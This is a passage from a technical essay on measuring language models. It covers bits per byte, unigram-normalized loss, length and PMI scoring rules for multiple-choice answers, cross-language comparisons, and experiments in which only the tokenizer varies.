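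In the same test, the uniform model's multiple-choice accuracy on the option letters of MMLU is 22.95% at every vocabulary size, because it always ends up with the first option, which is correct that often. Its bits per byte on the correct letters, however, ranges from 4.34 to 10.00. Within a question, every letter's token has the same negative log-probability, which cancels in comparisons between letters but still counts in the average over bytes.

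### Unigram-normalized loss

Another remedy keeps the token as the unit and tries to cancel the effect of the vocabulary. Roh, Oh and Lee (2020), in *Unigram-Normalized Perplexity as a Language Model Performance Measure with Different Vocabulary Sizes*, divide the model's probability for each word by the word's overall frequency. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) turns this into a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_u = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})}{u(t_i)}$$

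Here $u(t)$ is the frequency of token $t$ in the tokenized text. A unigram model predicts every token from this frequency alone, so the formula gives the evaluated model's loss per token minus the unigram model's. This difference is usually negative, and lower is better.

Roh and colleagues defend the measure with a thought experiment. Suppose a vocabulary replaces one word with two interchangeable versions, and writers pick the first 30% of the time. The model's probability for that version and its frequency are both 30% of what they were for the original word, so their ratio doesn't change. The argument is correct, but the replacement leaves the number of tokens in the text unchanged. A subword tokenizer changes where the text is split, and neither this argument nor their experiment, which removed rare words from a vocabulary of 44,000, covers that case.

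Schaeffer and Koyejo show what happens when the cuts do change. Splitting the logarithm in the formula gives, with all losses in bits,

$$\mathcal{L}_u = \frac{B}{N} \times \left[ \text{bits per byte of the model} - \text{bits per byte of the unigram model} \right]$$

The tokenizer affects both the unigram model's score and the number of bytes per token in front of the bracket. In the earlier example, suppose the unigram model has a loss of 7.0 nats per token with Model 1's tokenizer and 7.3 with Model 2's. The normalized loss is then −5.0 for Model 1 and −4.9 for Model 2. Model 1 again scores better, although Model 2 gives the passage a far higher probability.

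*Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* supports the normalized loss by reporting a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character across its training runs, but most of that correlation appears to come from differences in model size. The runs mix models from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters (not counting the vocabulary), and larger models score better on any sensible measure. Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 points off the published graph and labelled each with its model size. Within a single size, where only the vocabulary varies, the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. After they subtracted each size's average from both measures, the overall correlation was 0.057.

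The separate correlations are noisy because there are so few runs at each model size, but the difference in the best vocabulary size is consistent. At every model size, bits per character was lowest with the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens, while the normalized loss was lowest with a vocabulary between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens. A developer using these runs to choose a tokenizer would therefore choose differently depending on the measure.

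*Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* uses its normalized loss to advise developers that larger models need larger vocabularies. It concludes that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 should have had a vocabulary of at least 216,000 tokens instead of 32,000. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), which normalizes by bytes, finds that the best average token length falls slowly as the training budget grows, from 3.69 bytes to 3.33 over a twentyfold increase. This suggests that larger budgets call for smaller vocabularies. The difference in units doesn't obviously explain the conflict, since on the 2024 runs the best vocabularies are even larger under a per-character measure than under the normalized loss. Schaeffer and Koyejo note that neither paper identifies the cause.

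### Why no metric has every desirable property

One response would be to look for a better metric. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that the search cannot fully succeed. They consider a model and its tokenizer as a pair, and call the probabilities that the pair gives to every possible text its predictions. They would like a metric to have three properties:

- **Only the truth scores best.** With the tokenizer fixed, the best expected score goes to predictions that match the true distribution of texts, and to no others.
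- **Same predictions, same score.** If two pairs assign identical probabilities to all texts, the metric rates them equally, even when their tokenizers cut those texts differently.
- **Untrained models tie.** Models that have learned nothing get the same score under every tokenizer.

To prove this, suppose that two tokenizers have untrained models, $U_1$ and $U_2$, that make different predictions, and that real texts follow the predictions of $U_1$. In principle, a model $C$ can always use the first tokenizer and make the same predictions as $U_2$, because the tokenizer loses no information and the probability of each next token can take any value. $U_1$ matches the true distribution and $C$ doesn't, so $U_1$ scores better than $C$ by the first property. By the second property, $C$ scores the same as $U_2$. Hence $U_1$ scores better than $U_2$, and the untrained models don't tie.

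The full version of the theorem covers only texts of one fixed length in bytes, and it adjusts each untrained model so that all its probability falls on canonical tokenizations of those texts. It also assumes that a model can represent any distribution. A real network of limited size might be unable to make the copy, so the theorem rules out a metric that works for all possible models but leaves a small possibility of one that works for a narrower set.

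| Metric | Only the truth scores best | Same predictions, same score | Untrained models tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | Yes | No | No |
| Bits per byte | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bits per byte minus the untrained score | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unigram-normalized loss | Yes | No | Yes, if the unigram model counts as untrained |

### A defect, or a fact about the pair?

The theorem doesn't settle which of the three properties to give up. For most purposes, the tie between untrained models seems the least valuable. Those models assign different probabilities to English text, so a compression program built on one would produce smaller files than a program built on another. Bits per byte measures this difference correctly, and the difference is an error only if the goal is to score the network separately from its tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo grant that the unit is a good measure of how many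 bits a network and tokenizer pair needs to encode a text.

Two tokenizer-model pairs that make identical predictions get the same score in bits per byte, even if one network had to learn more to make them. This matters more when researchers want to know what the network learned. Before training, a model that reads single bytes scores 8 bits per byte, while one that reads English tokens scores near 3. Subtracting the starting score would measure each model's progress, but it would also penalize a good tokenizer, because the pair with the better tokenizer would get a worse score for the same predictions.

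The untrained test doesn't measure how much of the head start remains after training, but not all of it can remain. The gap between the best and the largest English vocabulary is 0.69 bits per byte, nearly as much as the total score of 0.76 that Vieira and colleagues measured for Llama-3.2-1B. Training can evidently also change the order of the vocabularies. In the runs of *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, the trained models did best at 96,256 tokens, not near 24,000, though the training text was different.

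The one published reply that Schaeffer and Koyejo discuss does not address this dispute. In October 2026, Tomasz Limisiewicz, an author of *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, responded on X to their finding that, for trained models, bits per byte on a benchmark's own text correlates weakly with the benchmark score. By their account, he argues that bits per byte should be measured on held-out text from the training mixture, where it gives a good but imperfect early signal of performance. They answer that the direction of such a correlation depends on which text one picks. Neither argument concerns the theorem or untrained models.

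### Comparisons across languages

Bits per byte is hard to compare across languages because the byte count depends on the text, and the models are no longer reading the same text. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, English takes about one byte per character, Arabic about two, and Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean about three, as *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) notes when it plots bits per byte for several languages. A comparison needs to account for the byte premium, which is the number of bytes a language needs to express the same content, relative to English. *Explaining and Mitigating* (2025) quotes byte premiums of 3.51 for Burmese and 3.94 for Shan. A model that gives a Shan sentence and its English translation the same probability would therefore score almost four times better in bits per byte on the Shan sentence.

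Bytes per character alone can be misleading. Chinese characters take three bytes each, but a Chinese sentence uses so few that it is often shorter in bytes as well as in characters. Its scores per byte and per character then both look worse than they should.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) measures the size of these distortions using 50 small GPT-2 models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. The training texts are translations of each other, with about 20 million words per language, so all the models were trained on the same content. The study scores the models on FLORES-200, a set of parallel translations, and checks how closely each measure follows the length of the text, including the simplest measure, the undivided total loss on a sentence.

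| Measure | Length in | Rank correlation with that length |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte | Bytes | −0.94 |
| Bits per character | Characters | −0.81 |
| Loss per token | Tokens | −0.93 |
| Total loss per sentence | Bytes | +0.14 |
| Total loss per sentence | Characters | −0.38 |
| Total loss per sentence | Tokens | −0.19 |

Chinese ranked last in both bits per byte and bits per character. Ranking the models by loss per token mostly sorted them by vocabulary size, smallest first, regardless of language. None of the three correlations for total loss is statistically significant, but with only ten languages, the tests against bytes and characters could easily miss a moderate effect.

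*Apples to Apples?* recommends total loss on parallel text, which seems right for comparisons across languages. The method needs translations that carry the same content, and a translator who spells out what the original left implicit will raise the total. It also doesn't remove the head start, so untrained models with different tokenizers still get different scores. For models of one language, total loss is bits per byte times the length of the text, so both measures rank the models in the same order.

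## Scoring rules for answers of different lengths

Bits per byte lets a researcher compare several models on one text, whereas answer-text scoring uses one model to rank several short texts, which usually differ in length. The researcher therefore needs a rule for comparing the scores of answers such as "iron" and "a mixture of molten iron and nickel". Scoring option letters avoids this problem because every candidate is one letter long.

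### Four rules applied to one question

EleutherAI describes four rules for ranking answers. In the formulas below, $x$ is the prompt with the question, $y$ is the answer, and $u$ is a prompt without the question, such as "Answer:".

| Rule | Score of an answer | Where developers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | $\log P(y \mid x)$ | The evaluation harness, as "acc" |
| Per token | $\log P(y \mid x)$ ÷ number of tokens | GPT-3, on most tasks |
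| Per byte or character | $\log P(y \mid x)$ ÷ number of bytes or characters | The harness, as "acc_norm"; the Llama models |
| PMI | $\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid u)$ | GPT-3, on three benchmarks |

The first three rules appeared earlier in the breathing mask example. The plain sum favours short answers, and testers divide it by the number of tokens or bytes to offset that.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, so a phrase does not score higher just because it is common. Unlike the other three rules, it needs a second run of the model for each answer. GPT-3's developers used it on ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, and according to EleutherAI, their only stated reason was that it improved the scores.

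Suppose a question has three answers with the following invented figures:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability with the question | −4 | −6 | −7 |
| Log-probability without the question | −7 | −10 | −9 |
| Tokens | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Bytes | 5 | 9 | 14 |

The choice of rule is enough to make any of the three the model's answer:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −4 | −6 | −7 | A |
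| Per token | −4.0 | −2.0 | −3.5 | B |
| Per byte | −0.80 | −0.67 | −0.50 | C |
| PMI | 3 | 4 | 2 | B |

Suppose a second model gives every string the same probability as the first, but its tokenizer encodes B as one token and C as four. The per-token scores for A, B and C become −4.0, −6.0 and −1.75, so B drops from first place to last and C moves to first. The other three rows do not change.

Byte and character counts are nearly interchangeable in English. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, describes the harness's rule as division by characters, while EleutherAI describes it as division by bytes. The two counts can disagree about which answer is longer when the options mix scripts. For example, "3000" has four characters and four bytes, while its Chinese equivalent "三千" has two characters and six bytes, so "3000" is longer in characters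 but shorter in bytes.

Dividing by length can also change scores on tasks that don't need it. Gu and colleagues found that dividing by characters happened to raise some models' scores slightly on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, because "yes" has one more letter than "no". If a model gives " no" a probability of 0.50 and " yes" 0.42, the log-probabilities are −0.69 and −0.87. Divided by three and four characters (with the leading space), they become −0.231 and −0.217, so "yes" gets the higher score.

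### Why dividing by length can favour long answers

Some simple algebra shows how the cure can overshoot. The first token of an answer is often the hardest to predict, and later ones are easier because the first has narrowed down what can follow. Suppose a typical answer of $m$ tokens therefore has a log-probability of $-(s + rm)$, where $s$ is a fixed starting cost and $r$ is the cost of each token. The two rules give

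$$\text{plain sum} = -s - rm, \qquad \text{per token} = -\frac{s}{m} - r$$

The plain sum falls as $m$ grows, which favours short answers. The per-token score rises as $m$ grows, because a long answer spreads the starting penalty $s$ over more tokens. Suppose a one-token answer and a four-token answer suit the question equally well, with $s = 4$ and $r = 1$. Their plain sums are −5 and −8, so the short answer ranks first. Their per-token scores are −5 and −2, which reverses the ranking.

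Under this simple model, the plain sum is fair if extra tokens barely lower the score or if all the answers are equally long. Dividing by length is fair if there is no starting penalty. Real answers will mostly fall between these cases.

Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, reports that dividing by length often over-corrects in practice, creating a bias towards longer answers. The strength of this bias, and of the plain sum's bias towards shorter answers, depends on how much answer lengths vary in the benchmark. Oostermeijer proposes a replacement, Bayesian accuracy, which computes the posterior probability of each answer under an explicit prior over answer length. This removes linear length effects, such as the term $rm$ in the algebra above.

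Bayes' theorem suggests one form that such a rule could take. The posterior probability of an answer is proportional to its prior probability times $P(x \mid y)$, the probability of the question given the answer, which in turn is proportional to $P(y \mid x) / P(y)$. A tester could approximate $P(y)$ by the probability of a typical answer of the same length. Leaving out constants, and writing $\pi(m)$ for the prior probability of an answer with $m$ tokens, this gives

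$$\text{score}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) + rm + \log \pi(m)$$

Here the tester adds a length correction, whereas the older rules divide by length. With $r = 1.5$ and the same prior for every length, answers A, B and C from the example score −2.5, −1.5 and −4.0, so B wins. With the second tokenizer they score −2.5, −4.5 and −1.0, so C wins. A rule of this form therefore depends on the tokenizer as much as per-token division does if it counts tokens, and the tester would have to count bytes to avoid that.

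Oostermeijer's rule had a consistently lower length bias than both plain and length-normalized accuracy, across benchmarks and numbers of solved examples in the prompt. It requires no additional runs of the model, so testers could adopt it easily. But a lower length bias does not necessarily make it a better measure of knowledge, because a correction that depends only on length makes the same adjustment for a rare phrase as for a stock phrase of the same length.

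Researchers who write their own questions can give all the candidate answers the same number of tokens, so that the plain sum of log-probabilities has no length bias. *Anosognosia in LLMs*, a 2026 study, does this to test whether models can identify the numerical precision at which they run. Its candidate answers (such as "16-bit") also share the same format. But researchers who add a model with a different tokenizer have to check the token counts again.

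### Different wordings of the same answer

A correct answer can score low because its wording is rare, largely regardless of its length. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) uses a question from the benchmark CommonsenseQA about what a human should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may well put most of its probability on "a bathtub", a correct answer that isn't on the list. "Whirlpool bath" gets little because few people would phrase it that way, so "puddle" can score higher.

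In surface form competition, different wordings of one idea have to share a fixed amount of probability. Summing over tokenizations doesn't solve this, because the wordings are different strings. Biderman and colleagues treat the variety of wordings as the central problem of language model evaluation, since the best tools for recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested.

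Rewording a single option can change which answer a model ranks first. GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" when asked for the most populous nation in North America, but it ranked "Canada" first when Holtzman and colleagues replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A."

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the amount of competition as the total probability of the listed answers' unlisted synonyms, and points out that competition cannot change the prediction if all unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two answers. For example, if the top two answers have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30 and unlisted strings total 0.15, reassigning that 0.15 cannot reverse their order. With answer-text scoring, though, the listed answers often have only a small share of the total probability, so this guarantee probably applies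 to few questions. Showing the model the options moves probability onto them, but doesn't always improve accuracy.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed PMI normalization as a remedy. They found that a model's estimate of an answer's probability without context varies wildly, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 never learned to predict fragments of documents in isolation. They therefore estimate this probability after a short piece of the prompt that sets the type of answer. This is the word "because" for questions about causes, and "? the answer is:" for CommonsenseQA.

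To see what the subtraction repairs, write the probability of a wording as the probability of the idea times the share of that wording among all the ways to express it. If the share is the same with and without the question, it cancels:

$$\log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid u)} = \log \frac{P(\text{idea} \mid x) \times \text{share}}{P(\text{idea} \mid u) \times \text{share}} = \log \frac{P(\text{idea} \mid x)}{P(\text{idea} \mid u)}$$

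Suppose that after reading the question, a model gives the idea of a bath a probability of 0.60 and expresses it as "whirlpool bath" 2% of the time, so that phrase has a probability of 0.012. The idea of a puddle has a probability of 0.03 and is expressed as "puddle" 90% of the time, so "puddle" has a probability of 0.027 and scores higher on summed log-probability. Without the question, both ideas have a probability of 0.001. At the same wording rates, "whirlpool bath" then has a probability of 0.00002 and "puddle" 0.0009. The question makes "whirlpool bath" 600 times as probable and "puddle" only 30 times as probable, so PMI correctly picks "whirlpool bath".

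The same formula shows that PMI doesn't fully correct for wording, because a wording's share can change with the question. A question in formal language, for example, makes formal wordings more likely. PMI also divides by the prior probability of the idea itself, which penalizes a sensible answer that was likely from the start relative to a surprising one. The model still scores each option without seeing the others, which, as Holtzman and colleagues note, leaves no good way to handle "all of the above".

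Swapping the two halves of each question in the COPA benchmark is a way to test directly whether competition between wordings made the plain sum less accurate. COPA gives a statement and asks which of two options is its cause or effect, for example whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. In the swapped version, the model scores "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored string is the same both times, so no wording can compete with another. In one example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability of the answer from about −16 to −20 in the original version, but left the score in the swapped version at about −12.

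The accuracies are less clear than that example. If competition explains the weakness of the plain sum, swapping should help it about as much as PMI does. Averaged over the eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, the plain sum scores 71.9% on the original questions and 72.7% on the swapped ones, while PMI scores 74.8% on the originals. The swap therefore recovers only about a quarter of PMI's advantage. It improves the plain sum's score in four models, leaves it unchanged in one and lowers it in three, including the largest. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main cause and attribute the remaining difference to "so" and "because" not being exact opposites. That could be right, but these figures are weak support for the claim.

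They also offer two possible reasons why dividing by the number of tokens often works. The softmax may assign slightly too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, so longer answers lose more probability. Or division may act as a rough approximation of PMI. Byte-pair encoding tends to produce tokens of roughly similar frequency, so the number of tokens in an answer is a crude estimate of how improbable the answer is in general.

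### The best rule changes with the benchmark

Holtzman and colleagues compared the rules on 16 test sets with no solved examples in the prompt. PMI was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of them, depending on the model. Gu and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with 15 open base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and five solved examples in each prompt, and added division by character count. The table shows both comparisons for five benchmarks. The accuracies, in percent, are those of the largest GPT-3 model. "No question" is its accuracy when it picks the answer that is most probable without the question in the prompt.

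| Benchmark | Blind guessing | No question | Plain sum | Per token | PMI | Most frequent winner in OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 | PMI (all 15 models) |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 | PMI (8 models) |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 | PMI (10 models) |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 | Per character (13 models) |
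| HellaSwag | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 | Per character (all 15 models) |

The "no question" column explains much of the rest. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the most probable string without the question is the right answer only about one time in ten, well below chance. The right answers there tend to be unusual phrases, so subtracting each phrase's general probability helps. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, an answer's general probability helps identify the right one, and PMI removes that information. COPA doesn't fit this pattern, since PMI helps there even though the "no question" accuracy is slightly above chance.

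Holtzman and colleagues examined the failures by hand. ARC-Easy has many stock answers, such as one about ocean water evaporating and then condensing in the air. HellaSwag asks for the best continuation of a short passage, and GPT-2 generated the wrong options. These are usually on topic but odd in themselves, so the test largely measures whether an option reads like natural text.

OLMES fixes one rule per benchmark: PMI for the first three in the table, character normalization for ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU and two others, and the plain sum for BoolQ and WinoGrande. The rule makes no difference on WinoGrande because the scored text is identical for both options and only the prompt differs, as in the swapped version of COPA. On MMLU, PMI was best for slightly more models than character normalization, but Gu and colleagues chose character normalization to avoid PMI's extra run. The largest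 loss from using the fixed rules instead of the best rule for each model is 1.1 percentage points, on BoolQ.

Scores are comparable when developers agree on a rule, and developers have published conflicting scores for the same model partly because they haven't. It is harder to say whether these rules are the right ones, because Gu and colleagues chose them mainly for giving the highest accuracy. A rule that favours long answers will do well on any benchmark whose right answers are long, even if it measures knowledge no better. The length rule also interacts with the prompt format and the metric, so Qian and colleagues test whole setups.

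*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images, and splits the questions by whether the correct option is the shorter or the longer one. Both PMI and length normalization raised accuracy when the correct option was shorter and lowered it when it was longer, and the average gain was small or negative. A benchmark with mostly short correct answers would therefore have shown an improvement. The result is surprising for length normalization, because dividing a negative log-probability by a larger length should help the longer option.

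The right amount of correction may also differ between models. In *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) question the assumption that every model needs the same adjustment for length and word frequency. They study how well sentence probabilities match people's judgments of which sentences sound acceptable, so their conclusion may not hold for exam questions. If it does, a single fixed rule would favour some models over others even when they all share a tokenizer.

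### Scoring the shift caused by the question

If a model scores well above chance without seeing the question, part of its score doesn't come from understanding the question. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, measure how large that part is. For each question, they take the model's two highest-scoring answers and split the gap between their scores into the gap that remains when they delete the question and the amount the question adds. If the remaining gap is larger, they count the decision as driven by the answer choices.

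This was true of roughly 50% to 60% of decisions with answer-text scoring, and of 20% to 40% with option letters or with the hybrid format, in which the prompt lists the options and the tester scores their full text. Larger models made fewer such decisions, most clearly with answer-text scoring, and instruction-tuned models nearly always made fewer than their base versions. Length normalization did not help, and it sometimes made things worse on ARC-Challenge. Cho and colleagues describe this normalization as dividing by the number of tokens, but they ran their tests with the evaluation harness, whose normalized score divides by the number of bytes, so the finding probably applies to byte normalization.

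Their alternative is the Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, or NPSQ. With $Q$ for the question and $C$ for whatever the prompt contains about the choices, the score of an answer $y$ is

$$\text{NPSQ}(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid Q, C) - \log P(y \mid C)}{-\log P(y \mid C)} = 1 - \frac{\log P(y \mid Q, C)}{\log P(y \mid C)}$$

The numerator of the first fraction is the PMI score. The denominator is the largest value the numerator could reach, when the question makes the answer certain. NPSQ is therefore the fraction of the possible improvement that the question provides. The second form shows that NPSQ is also a kind of length normalization, using the answer's own improbability instead of its length.

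In the example with answers A, B and C, the PMI scores were 3, 4 and 2. Dividing them by 7, 10 and 9 gives 0.43, 0.40 and 0.22, so A wins under NPSQ although B wins under PMI. Tokenizing the answers differently would not change this, provided the string probabilities stay the same.

To test the rules, Cho and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each question with a text that no human would choose. They designed each text to exploit a particular scoring rule. The results below are for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

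| Planted option | Scoring it targets | Benchmark | Model switches to it | Accuracy lost (points) | Switches under NPSQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, everyone." | Answer text, plain sum | HellaSwag | 93.2% | 54.2 | Under 0.2% |
| A three-sentence welcome speech | Answer text, length-normalized | ARC-Challenge | 41.3% | 18.2 | Under 0.2% |
| An instruction to choose this letter | Option letters | MMLU | 27.5% | 11.5 | 10.1% |
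| A statement that this answer fits best | Hybrid, plain sum | MMLU | 24.7% | 8.6 | 5.7% |

The first two rows show length bias most clearly. A short greeting scores higher than nearly every real answer when log-probabilities are simply summed. With the normalized score, a longer greeting full of predictable words scores higher than the real answer in two cases out of five.

NPSQ's near-immunity in those rows is unsurprising, because the planted texts score well by being probable without the question, and NPSQ divides out that probability. PMI subtracts the same quantity and might also be robust to them, but Cho and colleagues compare NPSQ only with the plain and length-normalized scores. When the options are scored by letter or in the hybrid format, the planted text is part of the prompt, where it changes the scores of all the options, and NPSQ gives only partial protection.

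On the unaltered benchmarks, NPSQ gives higher accuracy than the other two rules with answer-text scoring and slightly lower accuracy with the other formats. It also changes how the models rank. A breakdown of the same Llama model's decisions on MMLU may explain why the formats differ. With answer-text scoring under the plain sum, the choices drove 52% of decisions, and only 32% of those were correct, compared with 59% of the decisions driven by the question. With option letters, the choices drove 24% of decisions, and 60% of those were correct.

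In answer-text scoring, a model's preference for an answer before it sees the question is mostly a nuisance, because it reflects length and familiar wording. When the prompt lists the options, the model can compare them and sometimes work out which is likely to be right, even without the question. Cho and colleagues would remove this preference too, because a person who guesses well from the options has not understood the question. A tester who wants to measure what the model knows about the subject might prefer to keep it, since ruling out absurd options also takes some knowledge.

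## Training experiments in which the tokenizer varies

The length rules above change how one model's answers rank against each other, but a tokenizer also affects what the model learns. Released models are poor evidence of that effect, because models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3 differ in training data and architecture as well as tokenizer. Several groups have therefore trained sets of models from scratch, changing the tokenizer and keeping everything else as constant as they could.

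### What each experiment holds fixed

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models, each with a different existing tokenizer. The smallest vocabulary has 259 tokens and covers single bytes, while the largest have more than 256,000. All the models have the same design, with about a billion parameters outside the tables that store the vocabulary. Any token that two vocabularies share started with the same random values in both models. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English and the rest split evenly among Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

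In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) mostly built new tokenizers, varying the algorithm, the pre-tokenization rules, and the training text. The paper covers 46 tokenizers, and the released collection is larger. Schaeffer and Koyejo use a subset of that collection in which every network has 24 layers and was trained on the same documents in the same order.

Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *SuperBPE*, compared their multi-word tokenizer with ordinary byte-pair encoding, using larger models of 8 billion parameters.

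| | Same for every model | Differs between models |
|---|---|---|
| TokSuite | Number of training tokens | Text read, from about 100 GB to 471 GB; size of the vocabulary tables |
| TokEval subset | Training documents and their order | Training tokens, from 9.0 to 10.5 billion; parameters, from 0.98 to 1.60 billion |
| SuperBPE | Parameters, vocabulary size, training compute | Text read, about 41% more for the best SuperBPE model |

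If one tokenizer produces longer tokens than another, two models can be trained on the same text or the same number of tokens, but not both. Altıntaş and colleagues kept the number of tokens equal because training on equal text would have taken different numbers of steps and left some models under-trained. They also trained four models on equal text to check this choice. In the main set of models, however, the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer was trained on nearly five times as much text as the byte model. Whether that is a flaw depends on the research question, since a developer who picks an efficient tokenizer also trains on more text in the same number of steps.

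The choice of which quantity to hold constant can reverse a result. In *Byte Language Models*, models that read bytes reach lower bits per byte than models that read ordinary tokens when both have the same number of parameters, but the token models do better when training compute is equal.

### Better scores with slightly worse compression

In the main SuperBPE comparison, bits per byte and task scores rank the models differently. The best SuperBPE model averaged 43.8% on 30 tasks, against 39.8% for the model with ordinary byte-pair encoding, but its bits per byte was slightly worse, at 0.7482 against 0.7465.

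Liu and colleagues attribute this to how the loss is spread over tokens. The ordinary model makes many very easy predictions, such as " of" after " case", which SuperBPE avoids by having " case of" as one token. SuperBPE also makes fewer predictions with a very high loss, and the tokens that decide a task score tend to be hard ones. When Liu and colleagues excluded " the", " of" and " to" from the calculation, SuperBPE did better by 0.02 bits per byte. This comparison is somewhat uneven, because SuperBPE has absorbed most occurrences of those words into longer tokens, whose loss still counts.

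Another possible explanation is that the SuperBPE model may simply have learned to answer with option letters sooner, perhaps because it read 41% more text. Its average gain over the ordinary model was nearly 10 points on the 12 multiple-choice tasks, but about 0.3 points on the other 18, where the model has to produce an exact answer or working code. The multiple-choice tests probably used option letters, because the ordinary model scored only 29.7% on HellaSwag, where random guessing gives 25% and scoring the answer text usually gives far more. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite several studies in which the ability to answer with a letter appears abruptly during training. A lucky SuperBPE run is an unlikely explanation, since two other SuperBPE models with different settings also beat the ordinary one, but the comparison included only one ordinary model of this size.

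### Bits per byte against task scores

Schaeffer and Koyejo tested whether lower bits per byte correlates with higher benchmark scores across the 85 tokenizers in the TokEval subset. They measured bits per byte on the text of each benchmark, with every problem followed by its reference answer. For BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs, they used the grammatical sentence from each pair. If better compression meant better performance, the correlations between bits per byte and score would be strongly negative.

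| Benchmark | Task | Correlation | Strongest correlation that noise allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence of two | +0.02 | 0.90 |
| MBPP | Write short Python programs | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | Complete Python functions | −0.28 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths word problems | −0.30 | 0.66 |

The 95% intervals for BLiMP and MBPP include zero. Even on GSM8K, bits per byte accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in scores.

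The last column comes from runs that Meister repeated with the same tokenizer. Two such runs get different scores by chance, and on MBPP the scores of different tokenizers are spread only 1.2 times as widely as the scores of repeat runs. If the spread is *k* times the noise, and the noise is independent, no quantity can be expected to correlate with the score more strongly than

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{k^2}}$$

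For MBPP this is about 0.55, and noise in the bits per byte lowers it to 0.51. All four correlations are less than half the limit that noise imposes, and Schaeffer and Koyejo conclude that noise does not explain why they are weak. Noise does explain part of the weakness. Dividing each correlation by its limit, a standard rough correction, gives moderate correlations of about −0.45 for GSM8K, −0.43 for MBPP and −0.36 for HumanEval. BLiMP is stronger evidence against trusting bits per byte than the other three benchmarks, because its scores are the least noisy and show no relationship with bits per byte.

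Meister measured noise by retraining five tokenizer configurations three or four times each. The standard deviation between runs was 0.00109 bits per byte on held-out text. The 20 best newly built tokenizers were within 0.0069 bits per byte of each other, and most neighbours in the ranking differed by less than one standard deviation. For separate models trained on maths and code, the standard deviation on MBPP was 6.4 percentage points, more than the gap between any two neighbours. Meister therefore recommends using such results to discard bad tokenizers, and running further training experiments to choose between good ones.

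Predicting performance from the tokenizer alone would avoid training a model, but here too a statistic can track compression without tracking task scores. In Meister's experiments, a measure of how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary had a rank correlation of −0.80 with bits per byte on the languages in the training data, but no significant correlation with any task score. The only statistic that tracked MBPP scores was how well token boundaries match the syntax of code, and Meister attributes this relationship to the handling of line breaks. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) examined three sets of models and found no tokenizer statistic that reliably predicts performance across sets, languages and tasks.

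The results also depend on the text used to measure bits per byte. Tomasz Limisiewicz recommends using held-out text from the training mixture. This works well on GSM8K, where the rank correlation between bits per byte and score is −0.65, about as strong as the noise allows. It works less well on HumanEval (−0.26), MBPP (−0.16) and BLiMP (+0.11). When bits per byte is measured on multilingual text, tokenizers with worse values tend to score better on MBPP (+0.36) and BLiMP (+0.31).

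Schaeffer and Koyejo answer that a correlation between compression of one text and performance on another doesn't show that compression measures the skill. Over the same tokenizers, the rank correlation with bits per byte on GSM8K's own text is only −0.22. A developer who wants only an early signal may not mind why the held-out text works, but would still have to know beforehand which text works for which benchmark, and −0.65 on one benchmark out of four is weak evidence for that.

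### The three parts of a correct answer's cost

Schaeffer and Koyejo give a general reason for the disagreement. Bits per byte counts every bit needed to encode the correct answer, while a task score depends on only some of those bits.

Let $x$ be the prompt, $c^*$ the correct option and $y^*$ the exact text of the correct answer. Let $F$ be the event that the model's response is one of the options at all, and $Y$ the option it picks. To produce $y^*$, the model must give one of the options, it must be the right one, and the wording must match. By the chain rule, the probability of $y^*$ is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, so their costs in bits add up:

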